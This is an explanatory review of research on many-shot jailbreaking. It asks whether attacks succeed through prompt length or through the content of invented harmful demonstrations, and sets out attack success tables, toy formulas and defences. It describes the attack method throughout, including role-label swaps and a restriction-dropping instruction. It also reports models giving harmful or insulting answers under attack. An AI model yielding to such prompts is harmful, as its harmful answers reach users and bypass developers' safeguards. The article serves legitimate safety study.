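# Does context length or demonstration content make many-shot jailbreaks work?

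## What a many-shot attack is, and two explanations of why it works

Many-shot jailbreaking gets a language model to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. An attacker fills the prompt with tens to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a real harmful question at the end. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models from several companies and found that they gave more harmful answers when the prompt contained more invented exchanges. Each added exchange also makes the prompt longer, and researchers have since disagreed about whether models comply because of what the exchanges show or because of the prompt's length.

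A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers first train it on a vast body of text, after which it can continue almost any text, including harmful text. They then train it further, using sample conversations and rewards for good responses, to decline requests such as one for help building a weapon. This refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A many-shot attack works entirely through the prompt, without changing the weights.

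A many-shot attack needs a model with a large context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company's public summary of the research, put the typical window at about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 and some models' windows at 1,000,000 or more by April 2024. A 4,000-token window holds around sixteen exchanges of 250 tokens each, so hundreds of them would not have fitted into the earlier models' windows.

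The attack also relies on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, if a user writes several English words, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English word, a capable model will usually supply the French. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) traces the first clear case of in-context learning to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Researchers call each example a demonstration, or shot, and in a many-shot attack each one is an invented question with its answer.

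Prompt layouts differ slightly between studies. Anil and colleagues wrote the demonstrations as one long dialogue, in random order, and sent it to the model as a single message. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) entered them as earlier turns of the conversation. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) put an instruction to the model before the demonstrations. In most of their experiments the instruction was to drop its restrictions, so the prompt pushed the model toward compliance even before the first demonstration.

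### How researchers score an attack

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test questions to which the model gives a harmful answer, according to a judge that is usually another language model. The compliance rate is the share that the model does not refuse, whatever the quality of the answer. The two rates can differ because a model that answers a question about explosives with nonsense has complied without giving a harmful answer. They are most likely to differ in very long prompts, where a model's output sometimes degrades.

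In practice, attack success rates and compliance rates differ less than their definitions suggest. Kim and colleagues report attack success rates judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was 96% accurate when they checked it. But they told the judge that the questions were almost always harmful and asked it to decide whether the model accepted or rejected them. Anil and colleagues counted successes with a refusal classifier. Both figures are therefore close to a compliance rate, which Dai and Patel report directly as one minus the share of refusals.

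Negative log-likelihood works differently, because it requires no generated answer. The researcher picks a fixed harmful answer *a\** to the real question *q\** and reads off the probability that the model gives to it after *n* demonstrations:

NLL = −log P(*a\** | *q*₁, *a*₁, …, *qₙ*, *aₙ*, *q\**)

The reported figure is an average over many test questions and many sampled sets of demonstrations. A lower figure means the harmful answer has become more likely. Anil and colleagues favoured this measure for studying trends because it shows changes even when successful attacks are too rare to appear in a sample of answers.

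Because negative log-likelihood is so sensitive, it can drop sharply while the attack still fails. If demonstrations raise the probability of each token in a 100-token answer from 0.3 to 0.4, the negative log-likelihood drops from about 120 to about 92. That looks like a large effect on a graph, but the model remains overwhelmingly unlikely to write that answer and may still open with a refusal. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Negative log-likelihood fell steadily as they added demonstrations, while the attack success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. They also point out that negative log-likelihood tends to fall as a context grows, which makes it a poor way to distinguish the effect of harmful content from the effect of length.

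### Count and length rise together

An attack with 128 demonstrations of 250 tokens each has a prompt of 32,000 tokens, and one with 256 such demonstrations has a prompt of 64,000. Because the two quantities rise together, a graph of success against the number of demonstrations has the same shape as a graph of success against context length, the number of tokens in the prompt. No statistical analysis of such data can determine which quantity made the attack work. The figure of 250 is realistic, since the main set of harmful demonstrations that Kim and colleagues built averages about 248 tokens per demonstration.

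To separate the effect of context length from that of the demonstrations, a researcher can keep the number of tokens fixed and either change what the text says, which gives a length-matched control, or divide the text into more or fewer demonstrations. Kim and colleagues took the second approach. They assembled sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful demonstrations, using exchanges of roughly 1,024, 256 and 64 tokens respectively, so that each set fills about 128,000 tokens. This introduces a smaller confound, because the sets with more demonstrations also have shorter ones, and a two-line answer may show less of a compliant assistant's behavior than a full page does.

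### The in-context learning explanation

Anil and colleagues proposed that a many-shot attack is ordinary in-context learning with a harmful pattern. The prompt shows an assistant that answers everything, and the model continues in the same way. Part of their case was that negative log-likelihood falls along a similar power law on harmless tasks.

One way to make this precise is to treat the model as if it were weighing evidence by Bayes' theorem. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, model in-context learning as a set of prior probabilities over possible tasks, which each example in the prompt then shifts. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, apply the idea to jailbreaks with just two possibilities, a safe mode and a harmful mode. In their formula each demonstration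 adds a quantity of evidence to the logarithm of the odds. If every demonstration adds the same amount, the sum becomes a product:

odds of complying = prior odds × *r*ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of demonstrations, and *r* is how many times likelier each one is if the assistant answers harmful requests than if it refuses them. As a hypothetical example, if the prior odds of complying are 1 to 1,000 and *r* is 1.05, the probability of complying is about 0.005 after 32 harmful demonstrations, about 0.02 after 64, about 0.34 after 128, and above 0.99 after 256. Each demonstration raises the odds by the same 5%, but the probability stays low for the first 64 demonstrations and then rises quickly.

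On this account, refusal training lowers the prior odds. Arora and colleagues fitted their model to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training and concluded that training had made harmful behaviour less probable at the outset without making it harder to learn from examples. If so, an attacker can offset the training by adding demonstrations. In the toy calculation, if training cuts the prior odds tenfold, to 1 to 10,000, the attacker needs only about 47 more demonstrations to get back to the same odds.

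By contrast, benign demonstrations, in which a user asks something harmless and receives a helpful answer, should have little effect. Such an exchange is about equally likely whether or not the assistant refuses harmful requests, so *r* is close to 1 and the probability stays at 0.001 however many demonstrations the prompt contains. Zhang and colleagues instead treat benign demonstrations as counter-evidence, which puts *r* below 1; at 0.99, 128 of them would lower the probability to about 0.0003. A value slightly above 1 is also plausible if the model infers only that the assistant always answers. Dai and Patel designed their experiments to distinguish these possibilities.

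The effect of repetition is harder to predict. Once a prompt has shown the same exchange several times, another copy is nearly certain whichever kind of assistant is speaking, so its *r* should move toward 1. Zhang and colleagues account for this by subtracting a redundancy term for every pair of similar harmful demonstrations. If that term is the same for each pair, enough identical copies would eventually push the odds down again, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of demonstrations, but this is probably a quirk of the formula. Arora and colleagues assume for simplicity that all examples are identical and produce identical updates. An experiment with repeated text therefore tests particular versions of the in-context learning explanation more than the general idea.

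### The signal dilution explanation

The rival explanation, signal dilution, is based on how a model processes a long prompt. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention. At each step, the model scores every token in view for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one (a conversion called softmax), and averages the tokens' contents using those weights. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes this as a budget of one shared among more positions as the text grows, so the share available to any useful token falls. The signal dilution hypothesis is that adding text of any kind weakens whatever leads a model to refuse, through this or a similar process.

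A second toy calculation, again an illustration with invented numbers, shows the size such an effect could have. Suppose that *m* tokens carry the refusal signal and that each receives *w* times the attention weight of any other token. In a prompt of *L* tokens their share of attention is

share = *mw* / (*mw* + *L* − *m*)

With *m* = 50 and *w* = 20, the share is about 0.51 when the prompt has 1,000 tokens, 0.20 when it has 4,000, and 0.03 when it has 32,000. The content of the other tokens doesn't affect the share.

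The toy model's result depends heavily on the assumption that *w* stays fixed. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) supports the model's general direction by proving that if relevance scores have an upper and a lower limit, attention cannot stay concentrated once a sequence is long enough. But designers can change how scores are converted into attention. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) tests a method that multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the amount of text, which in effect makes *w* rise with *L*. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), by Shen, Zhang and colleagues, studies agents that lose track of safety instructions given many turns earlier. It states that attention to the safety tokens must fall if their combined weight before the conversion does not rise and the combined weight of everything else does not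 shrink. Neither condition is guaranteed, because added text can change the scores themselves. The paper also notes that attention is not the same as compliance. Inferring fewer refusals from a smaller share of attention requires a further assumption about how the model uses the signal.

Measured attention also falls as the text gets longer, but by less than in the toy model. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured the attention that six guard models (classifiers that label text safe or unsafe) gave to a harmful passage inside harmless text. It fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the whole text grew from 256 to 32,768 words. The toy formula gives a factor of about 28 over the same range, counted in tokens. The comparison is rough because guard models are not chat assistants and the passages varied in size, but it suggests that the toy model's drop from 0.51 to 0.03 overstates what happens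 in a real system.

It is also unclear which tokens carry the refusal signal in a many-shot attack. The agents that Shen and colleagues tested had a safety rule written in specific tokens in the conversation. Refusal training changes the weights instead, so the obvious candidates in the prompt are the words that make the final question recognisably harmful. Such words can become harder for a model to detect in a longer prompt. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports that LLaMA-3 became worse at detecting a fixed number of harmful sentences as the number of harmless ones around them grew. But if harmful text anywhere in the prompt adds to the signal, harmful demonstrations would strengthen it, and they would weaken refusal less than harmless text of the same length.

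Dai and Patel use "dilution" for nearly the opposite result, a fall in harmful compliance when benign demonstrations are added to the harmful ones. "Offsetting effect" is a clearer name for this result.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares prompts of equal length. "Rise" means how much compliance increases compared with asking the same question with nothing before it. "Off-topic" demonstrations are harmful but cover a different subject from the real question.

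| Text before the real question | In-context learning | Signal dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful demonstrations | Large rise | Rise that depends only on length |
| Benign demonstrations | No change or a fall; a small rise if the model learns "always answer" | The same rise |
| Off-topic harmful demonstrations | Rise, smaller if the pattern looks specific to one subject | The same rise |
| One harmful demonstration, repeated | Smaller rise than with varied ones | The same rise |
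| One benign demonstration, repeated | Little or no change | The same rise |
| Meaningless text | No change, unless a question-and-answer layout alone suggests compliance | The same rise |
| More harmful demonstrations in the same number of tokens | Larger rise, if short demonstrations are as informative as long ones | No difference |

The condition in the last row matters because Arora and colleagues found that longer examples generally made in-context learning more efficient in small models trained from scratch. If a demonstration of 1,024 tokens carried as much evidence as sixteen of 64 tokens, in-context learning would also predict no difference, so a flat result would not count against it. The rows for benign and meaningless text separate the explanations better, because the Bayesian formula can't easily produce a large rise there with any plausible value of *r*.

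Both explanations can be true at once, and one could hide the other. In the toy example, suppose that 32,000 tokens of any text raise the prior odds of complying from 1:1,000 to 1:100. Filler alone (text that doesn't show harmful requests being answered) would then give a compliance probability of about 0.01. The 128 harmful demonstrations would give 0.34 if length had no effect, and about 0.84 if it did. An experimenter who tried only filler would be looking for a rise of less than one percentage point, which is less than half an extra success on the 50 test questions Kim and colleagues used. So a null result with filler alone does not rule out a large length effect when harmful demonstrations are present. A better test varies filler and demonstrations separately and also tries them together.

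### Length effects and superposition

A length effect might seem to be evidence about how models store information. Many interpretability researchers think that a model represents each feature, such as "this request is dangerous", as a direction in the space of its internal activity. They also think that a model represents more features than that space has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. If so, a long prompt could activate many features, some of which overlap with the direction that represents refusal and interfere with it.

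Attention can become thinner without directions overlapping. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* argues that lower attention need not change a layer's output much. If irrelevant text maps to directions at right angles to the relevant ones, the layer can discard it, and a later normalisation step restores the strength of what remains. Interference would require the directions to overlap, and behaviour alone does not show whether they do.

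Other causes would produce the same fall in refusals. One is that a model tracks each token's position in the sequence and may handle positions badly if they were rare in its training. Kim and colleagues had to use YaRN, a technique that stretches a model's position coding to longer texts, for their Qwen models, and Chen and colleagues name positional extrapolation as a possible source of the length-related losses in guard models. Another possible cause is a general loss of ability. Shen and colleagues gave agents a task with a safety rule, inserted about 6,000 tokens of harmless chat, and then asked them to resume the task without restating the rule. Compared with a short history, Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe completions rose from 4.9% to 25.0% of runs, but its safe completions fell from 26.2% to 3.5%, and half of the long runs ended with no meaningful progress. Looking only at the unsafe completions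 would suggest a safety problem, when the model could barely do the task.

If interference is the cause, fillers of equal length should do different amounts of damage depending on the features they activate. But content also matters in in-context learning, so that result would fit both explanations. To support superposition, researchers would have to look inside the model and show that the added text disturbs the refusal direction and that removing the disturbance restores refusals. Kim and colleagues did not attempt this, and they list attention weights and hidden states among the subjects for future work.

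## 2023 to 2024: more harmful demonstrations, more harmful answers

Researchers had weakened refusals with a handful of demonstrations before context windows could hold hundreds. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) put between 1 and 20 harmful demonstrations in front of requests from AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests. They tested GPT-4 and three open chat models of about 7 billion parameters each. They searched each response for refusal phrases, had a judge model assess it, and settled disagreements by hand. The table gives attack success rates from a revised version of the paper, which cites work from 2024. A dash means the prompt did not fit in the model's context window or they did not run the test.

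| Harmful demonstrations | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

The open models had context windows of 4,096 tokens, so the attack on Vicuna reached an 87% success rate without a very long prompt, though each added demonstration still made the prompt longer.

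Wei and colleagues explained the result with a theory close to the Bayesian one. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful mode, with a small initial weight λ, and a safe mode. They then prove that the following number of harmful demonstrations, *k*, is enough to bring the expected harmfulness of the answer within ε of what the harmful mode alone would give:

*k* ≥ (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

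Δ is the minimum evidence that one harmful answer provides for the harmful mode, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. With invented values of λ = 0.001, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, ten demonstrations are enough. If safety training makes λ ten times smaller, the number rises only to 13. The formula doesn't include the number of tokens, because the theory assumes that each mode responds to a question in the same way whatever came before it. So the theorem shows how a few demonstrations could be enough, assuming that length has no effect.

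One of their tests addresses length more directly. They put one or two demonstrations of an assistant refusing harmful requests before ten harmful demonstrations. Vicuna's attack success rate fell from 87% to 59% with one refusal and 56% with two, although the prompt was longer. If length alone made the attack work, the rate would not have fallen. But length could still have had a smaller effect, if the content of the refusals lowered the rate by more than the added length raised it.

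### From twenty demonstrations to hundreds

Anil and colleagues took the same idea to much longer prompts. They tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B, though they ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0 alone. Their main test set contained harmful requests in four categories, and their longest prompts for it had 205 demonstrations and nearly 70,000 tokens. The refusal classifier that counted successes agreed with human labels about 98% of the time on 2,000 examples. Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers at these rates:

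| Harmful demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The paper reports that success rates had not levelled off at the longest prompts. That holds for three of the categories, but the rate for discriminatory requests rose by only three points between 128 and 205 demonstrations and may already have been levelling off. The paper gives no error bars, but every rate in its table is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests 256 test questions per category and a standard error of about three points near the middle of the range.

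The other two tasks did not involve harmful requests. The first used yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and all five models gave the malign answer almost every time after around 128 demonstrations. The second used 568 harmless questions, with demonstrations in which the assistant insulted the user. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 demonstrations and more than 90% of the time after 256.

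These two tasks are some of the best evidence in the paper that the content of the demonstrations matters. Losing track of refusal training would not by itself explain why a model insults someone who asks about buying a guitar. If a long prompt had merely confused the models, they should have given the malign answer to a yes/no question about half the time. They must have learned the pattern from the demonstrations. This does not settle what happens with harmful requests, where weaker refusal alone would raise the success rate and length could add to the effect of the demonstrations.

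Some of the team also repeated the attack with separate code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 31% of them when the prompt contained 128 demonstrations. The most successful attack that HarmBench's creators had tried on Claude 2.0 got harmful answers to 2%.

### The power law

To study the trend, Anil and colleagues measured the negative log-likelihood of fixed harmful answers and found that it followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, *n*:

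NLL(*n*) = *C* × *n*⁻ᵅ + *K*

*K* is the level that the curve approaches as *n* grows without limit. *C*, which the paper calls the intercept, is the height of the curve above *K* at one demonstration. The exponent α sets how quickly that height shrinks, because each doubling of *n* divides it by 2 to the power α. If *K* is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope −α on a graph with logarithmic axes.

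The paper prints no fitted values for the three parameters, but its success rates allow a rough example. Take the deceptive requests, use minus the natural logarithm of the success rate in place of the negative log-likelihood, and set *K* to zero. The rate of 18.4% at 32 demonstrations gives 1.695, and the rate of 51.2% at 128 gives 0.670. From these two points,

α = ln(1.695 / 0.670) / ln(128 / 32) ≈ 0.67

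*C* = 1.695 × 32^0.67 ≈ 17.3

The resulting curve predicts success rates of 6.7% at 16 demonstrations and 34% at 64, close to the observed 5.9% and 36.7%. At 205 it predicts 61%, well below the observed 73%. At one demonstration it predicts about 3 successes in 100 million, but Claude 2.0 gave one harmful answer in 256. The paper says only that models follow the power law once there are enough demonstrations. An appendix gives a version that stays finite at zero demonstrations by replacing *n* with 1 + *n*/*n*_c, where *n*_c is another fitted constant.

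The paper's negative log-likelihoods are on a very different scale from those in the example because each covers every token of a long answer. For the harmful requests, the graph's axis runs from about 400 to 560.

### Whether the same curve means the same cause

Anil and colleagues also tested harmless tasks, using the base model behind Claude 2.0, which had not yet been through refusal training. They gave it demonstrations from six question-answering datasets covering subjects such as logic, trivia and common sense. On every dataset, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer fell along a power law as demonstrations were added. The researchers call the shape shared with the jailbreak curves "some evidence" for a related mechanism, and it supports little more than that. If one mechanism does produce both sets of curves, a developer who blocks the attack may also damage the model's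 ability to learn from harmless examples.

The difficulty is that the same curve also fits the number of tokens. If each demonstration has *t* tokens, the prompt has *L* = *nt* tokens, and

*C* × *n*⁻ᵅ = (*C* × *t*ᵅ) × *L*⁻ᵅ

The exponent is unchanged and only the constant differs. The paper also cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that a model's prediction error falls as a power law in the number of preceding tokens even on ordinary text without demonstrations.

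The paper's toy model makes the ambiguity more concrete. In it, a single attention head averages the summaries it reads from the end of each demonstration. Because the demonstrations are a random sample, the average stabilizes as *n* grows, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit is proportional to 1/*n*. The appendix describes a second mechanism that produces the same curve. The head also gives some attention to the token that marks the start of the text, and that token's share shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. If the start token gets as much attention as each summary, its share is 10% with nine demonstrations and 1% with 99. This also leaves a gap proportional to 1/*n*.

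This is a small example of signal dilution, although it appears in an appendix meant to support in-context learning. Content still matters in the toy model, because the limit depends on what the demonstrations contain, while their number determines how quickly the model reaches it. But the toy model is clearly incomplete. It gives an exponent of 1 for a model of any size, whereas the experiments on Claude models from "tiny" to "huge" found larger exponents in larger models on many tasks. That result fits in-context learning fairly well, since larger models are often better at learning from examples. There is no obvious reason to expect it under the signal dilution hypothesis.

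### A Bayesian curve fits about as well

Arora and colleagues fitted a curve based on a different idea of the mechanism. They built many-shot attack prompts from HarmBench and tested seven instruction-trained models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, on these and five other datasets. In their formula, the probability that the model gives to the next example of a behaviour after *n* examples is

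(ρ₊ × P₊^(*kn*+1) + ρ₋ × P₋^(*kn*+1)) / (ρ₊ × P₊^(*kn*) + ρ₋ × P₋^(*kn*))

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior weights of the demonstrated behaviour and of the alternatives, P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of an example under each, and *k* is the amount of learning per example. As *n* grows, the demonstrated behaviour dominates and the expression approaches P₊.

In theory, each added demonstration late in the Bayesian curve removes a constant fraction of the remaining gap, while the power law requires a doubling of the demonstrations to do so. But Arora and colleagues could not distinguish the two curves from their data. The average error across the seven models was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and 0.168 for the power law, and most differences between the formulas they compared were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula extrapolated better in small models trained on synthetic data.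 When the researchers fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points, the Bayesian formula's error on the rest was 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law. They do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

The fit provides little evidence about length, because *k* can absorb the number of tokens in each example, just as *C* can in the power law. Arora and colleagues also discarded the last 10% of each context window, where many models' performance degraded. That was sensible for fitting a learning curve, but it removed the data where an effect of length would probably have been easiest to see.

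The simplest Bayesian account, in which each demonstration multiplies the odds of complying by a constant, does not fit the 2024 data on deceptive requests. The odds grew by about 8% per demonstration between 16 and 32 demonstrations, but by only 0.9% between 64 and 128. One possible explanation is that similar demonstrations have diminishing returns. Another is that the success rates pool questions with very different prior odds, so the model complies with the easy ones early and needs far more demonstrations for the rest.

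### Changing the topic and the layout

An experiment that varied the topic of the demonstrations gives better evidence than the shape of the curve. Anil and colleagues kept the test questions in the deceptive category and drew the harmful demonstrations from different categories. The attack failed when every demonstration came from the discriminatory category. But demonstrations from all the categories except deception worked about as well as demonstrations on deception.

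Both prompts contained the same number of harmful demonstrations, so they should have been similar in length. The paper doesn't give token counts for each category, so this controls for length only approximately. Still, a modest difference in answer length could hardly explain why one attack failed and the other matched the baseline. A simple explanation is that the model learns in context which requests an assistant answers, and generalizes to all requests only when the demonstrations cover varied subjects.

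The advantage of varied topics is less certain than that single comparison suggests. Anil and colleagues repeated the test with each of the four categories as the target. Leaving the target category out of the demonstrations reduced success in most cases, although success still rose with more demonstrations. Kim and colleagues later failed to replicate the advantage of varied topics. The HarmBench tests don't resolve the question, although the paper presents them as confirming the importance of diversity. In the appendix's comparison, success was higher when the demonstrations came from the same category as the test question, with some questions repeated. This is evidence for relevance rather than diversity, because the comparison did not include narrow demonstrations on an unrelated subject.

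Changing the prompt's layout, by contrast, moved the intercept considerably but left the slope nearly the same. On the insult task, Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes seemed to make the attack somewhat more effective. The team suggests that the altered prompts looked less like the conversations used in safety training. The April 2024 version of the paper describes translating the dialogue itself, whereas the later conference version mentions only the labels. If the whole dialogue was translated, that condition changed much more than the layout.

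They also examined how the model represents unfamiliar labels internally. They used 1,000 ordinary conversations to calculate the direction in the model's internal activity that separates the user's label from the assistant's. They then replaced the labels in 100 other conversations with unrelated words, such as the names of fruit. Over the first few exchanges, the model's representation of each word moved toward its representation of the role the word stood for. This is direct evidence that a model learns the structure of a dialogue from the prompt. The analysis did not measure refusal, so it doesn't show that the model learns to comply in the same way.

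### Training raised the intercept and left the slope

Refusal training could make a many-shot attack harder in two ways. It could raise *C*, so that harmful answers start out less likely, or it could reduce α, so that each added demonstration helps less. Anil and colleagues tracked both during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers, and during reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for good ones. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, and neither reduced the slope. (One caption in the paper says that the intercept fell, but the text and the lower probability of harmful answers both imply a rise.)

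The example for deceptive requests shows why the slope matters more. With *K* at zero, the number of demonstrations needed to bring the negative log-likelihood down to a target *T* is

*n* = (*C* / *T*)^(1/α)

The attack reaches a 50% success rate (*T* = 0.693) at about 122 demonstrations when *C* is 17.3 and α is 0.67. Doubling *C* through training would raise that number to about 343, while halving α instead would raise it to about 15,000. A higher *C* can therefore protect a model with a limited context window, but the attack can still succeed if the window is made longer.

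Anil and colleagues then trained models specifically against the attack. The supervised training used prompts with up to ten demonstrations, always followed by a benign answer, and the tests used up to 30. Reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model also included attack prompts with up to ten demonstrations. As before, the intercept rose and the slope barely changed. They found that changes in how spread out the model's predictions were after reinforcement learning could account for only a small part of the rise in the intercept.

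An unchanged slope is consistent with in-context learning if training lowers only the prior odds, as Arora and colleagues concluded for Llama 3.1 8B. Signal dilution can also explain it, because training might strengthen the initial refusal signal while added text continues to weaken it at the same rate. The training results are therefore more useful for defending models than for choosing between the two explanations.

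### What the 2024 experiments controlled

Anil and colleagues controlled for the difficulty of the test questions when they measured success rates. They built the shorter prompts by removing demonstrations from the beginning of the longer ones, so every prompt length used the same final questions. But they did not hold the number of tokens constant while changing the number of demonstrations, and they did not replace the harmful demonstrations with benign ones or filler of equal length to see whether harmful answers still increased.

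Some of the other tests come close to a control for length. One experiment combined the many-shot attack with another jailbreak and included a short random suffix as a comparison. The suffix added a little meaningless text, but always alongside harmful demonstrations. Another experiment tested the defence that Wei and colleagues had proposed, putting 20 refusals in front of 205 harmful demonstrations. Attack success fell from 61% to 54% even though the prompt was longer, a smaller drop than in the earlier Vicuna result.

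Putting a warning before and after the attack worked much better, reducing the attack's success rate to 2%. The warning barely changed the prompt's length, so Claude 2.0 could still refuse after tens of thousands of tokens. This counts against the idea that a long context simply destroys a model's ability to refuse. It does not rule out signal dilution, because a warning next to the final question could supply a new signal that the preceding text had not weakened.

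The team also used benign demonstrations in its tests of targeted training, but for a different purpose. They measured the probability of a helpful answer to a harmless question after demonstrations of harmless questions with helpful answers. They also measured the probability of a benign answer to a harmful question after demonstrations of harmful questions with benign answers. With enough supervised training, neither probability changed much as the number of demonstrations increased to 30. If longer context steadily weakened refusals, benign answers to harmful questions should have become less likely, although the demonstrated refusals could have hidden a small effect.

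The team did not measure the probability of a harmful answer when harmless exchanges preceded a harmful question. The training data included prompts of that kind, but always with a benign answer as the target.

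## May 2025: number of harmful demonstrations against number of tokens

In May 2025, Kim and colleagues released a study that controlled for length, which the 2024 experiments had not done. They presented it that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They compared prompts with the same number of tokens but different numbers of harmful demonstrations, and concluded that context length is the main factor in whether a many-shot attack works. Part of their evidence comes from prompts of harmless or meaningless text. Their tests with varied harmful demonstrations support the conclusion only for prompts that nearly fill the context window, and only in some models.

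### The experiment

Kim and colleagues ran most of their tests on six open models, three from Meta (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.2-3B) and three from Alibaba (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-72B). The last number in each name is the model's parameter count in billions. The longest prompts had about 128,000 tokens, the most these models support. Each prompt consisted of an opening instruction, the demonstrations and one of 50 harmful questions.

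The researchers chose the questions by testing a larger set on Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o, with a neutral instruction and no demonstrations, and discarding any that the models answered. This removed ambiguous questions, and it also made the success rate with a neutral instruction start near zero, so demonstrations could raise it but hardly lower it.

The researchers ran each test five times, with the demonstrations in a different random order each time, and set the temperature to 0 so that the models always chose the most likely next token. They chose GPT-4o as the judge after comparing it with several alternatives, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's moderation service, on 500 samples from the datasets they used to build demonstrations. GPT-4o judged 96% of those samples correctly, but it may not be as accurate on answers that models give after 128,000 tokens.

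The published error bars cover only the variation between the five runs. With 50 questions, the choice of questions adds a standard error of about seven percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. The runs may also have been more alike than the design suggests. Qwen2.5-14B scored exactly 28% in all five runs with 64 demonstrations, which would be surprising if each run had used a different set. If the runs shared most of their demonstrations, a jump between two neighbouring points on a graph could come from the few demonstrations that differ between those points.

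The team counted successful attacks because negative log-likelihood can fall as a prompt grows even when the attacks keep failing. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* contains another example, in Llama-3.1-8B. After 48 harmful demonstrations, two judge models found 44% and 46% of the answers to one set of questions inappropriate. When the researchers replaced the model's standard role markers with invented ones, the figure was 1%, although the harmful answers still became more likely as they added demonstrations. But a success rate of zero doesn't show how close the model came to complying.

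### The same length with more or fewer demonstrations

The density test compared the three sets that each fill the context window, with 128 long, 512 medium or 2,048 short harmful demonstrations. At full length, Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers to 88.3%, 84.8% and 80.0% of the questions respectively. Using sixteen times as many demonstrations made no clear difference. With 128 demonstrations from each set, the rates were 88.3%, 4.2% and 68.0%, so the number of demonstrations alone predicted success poorly.

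The researchers inferred that length determines the pattern and that density only shifts the point at which success begins to decline. Their results at shorter lengths don't fit this inference well. The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-70B, with the number of demonstrations in brackets.

| Approximate tokens | Long demonstrations | Medium demonstrations | Short demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
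| 1,000 | 61.0% (1) | 34.2% (4) | 73.0% (16) |
| 2,000 | 60.5% (2) | 4.0% (8) | 62.0% (32) |
| 4,000 | 8.0% (4) | 0.0% (16) | 46.0% (64) |
| 8,000 | 6.0% (8) | 2.0% (32) | 68.0% (128) |
| 16,000 | 2.0% (16) | 1.3% (64) | 53.5% (256) |
| 32,000 | 2.0% (32) | 4.2% (128) | 22.5% (512) |
| 64,000 | 3.0% (64) | 4.0% (256) | 30.7% (1,024) |
| 128,000 | 88.3% (128) | 84.8% (512) | 80.0% (2,048) |

At 8,000 tokens, the success rate was 6.0% with long demonstrations and 68.0% with short ones. Context length can't explain this 62-point gap, because the prompts were equally long. The success rates for the three sets converge only in the last row.

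The in-context learning explanation explains the short-demonstration results somewhat better, since a prompt that contains more demonstrations should be more persuasive. But it also predicts that the medium set should be more successful than the long one, and at 2,000 tokens eight medium demonstrations produced a 4.0% success rate while two long ones produced 60.5%. The sets contain different questions and answers, so the content of the demonstrations may matter as well as their number. In the short set, the success rate was 24.5% with one demonstration, 1.5% with two and 25.0% with four.

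Success fell between 1,000 and 64,000 tokens, although both explanations in their simple form predict a rise. More harmful demonstrations should strengthen the pattern, and more text of any kind should weaken refusal, but something else outweighed both effects in this range.

Qwen2.5-7B is the other strong case. Attacks on it succeeded 92.0%, 86.6% and 64.0% of the time at full length with the long, medium and short sets, and 22.0%, 6.8% and 4.4% of the time at half that length. The short set, which had the most demonstrations, was the least effective at both lengths. For the other four models, the success rate at full length did not exceed 14.2% with any set.

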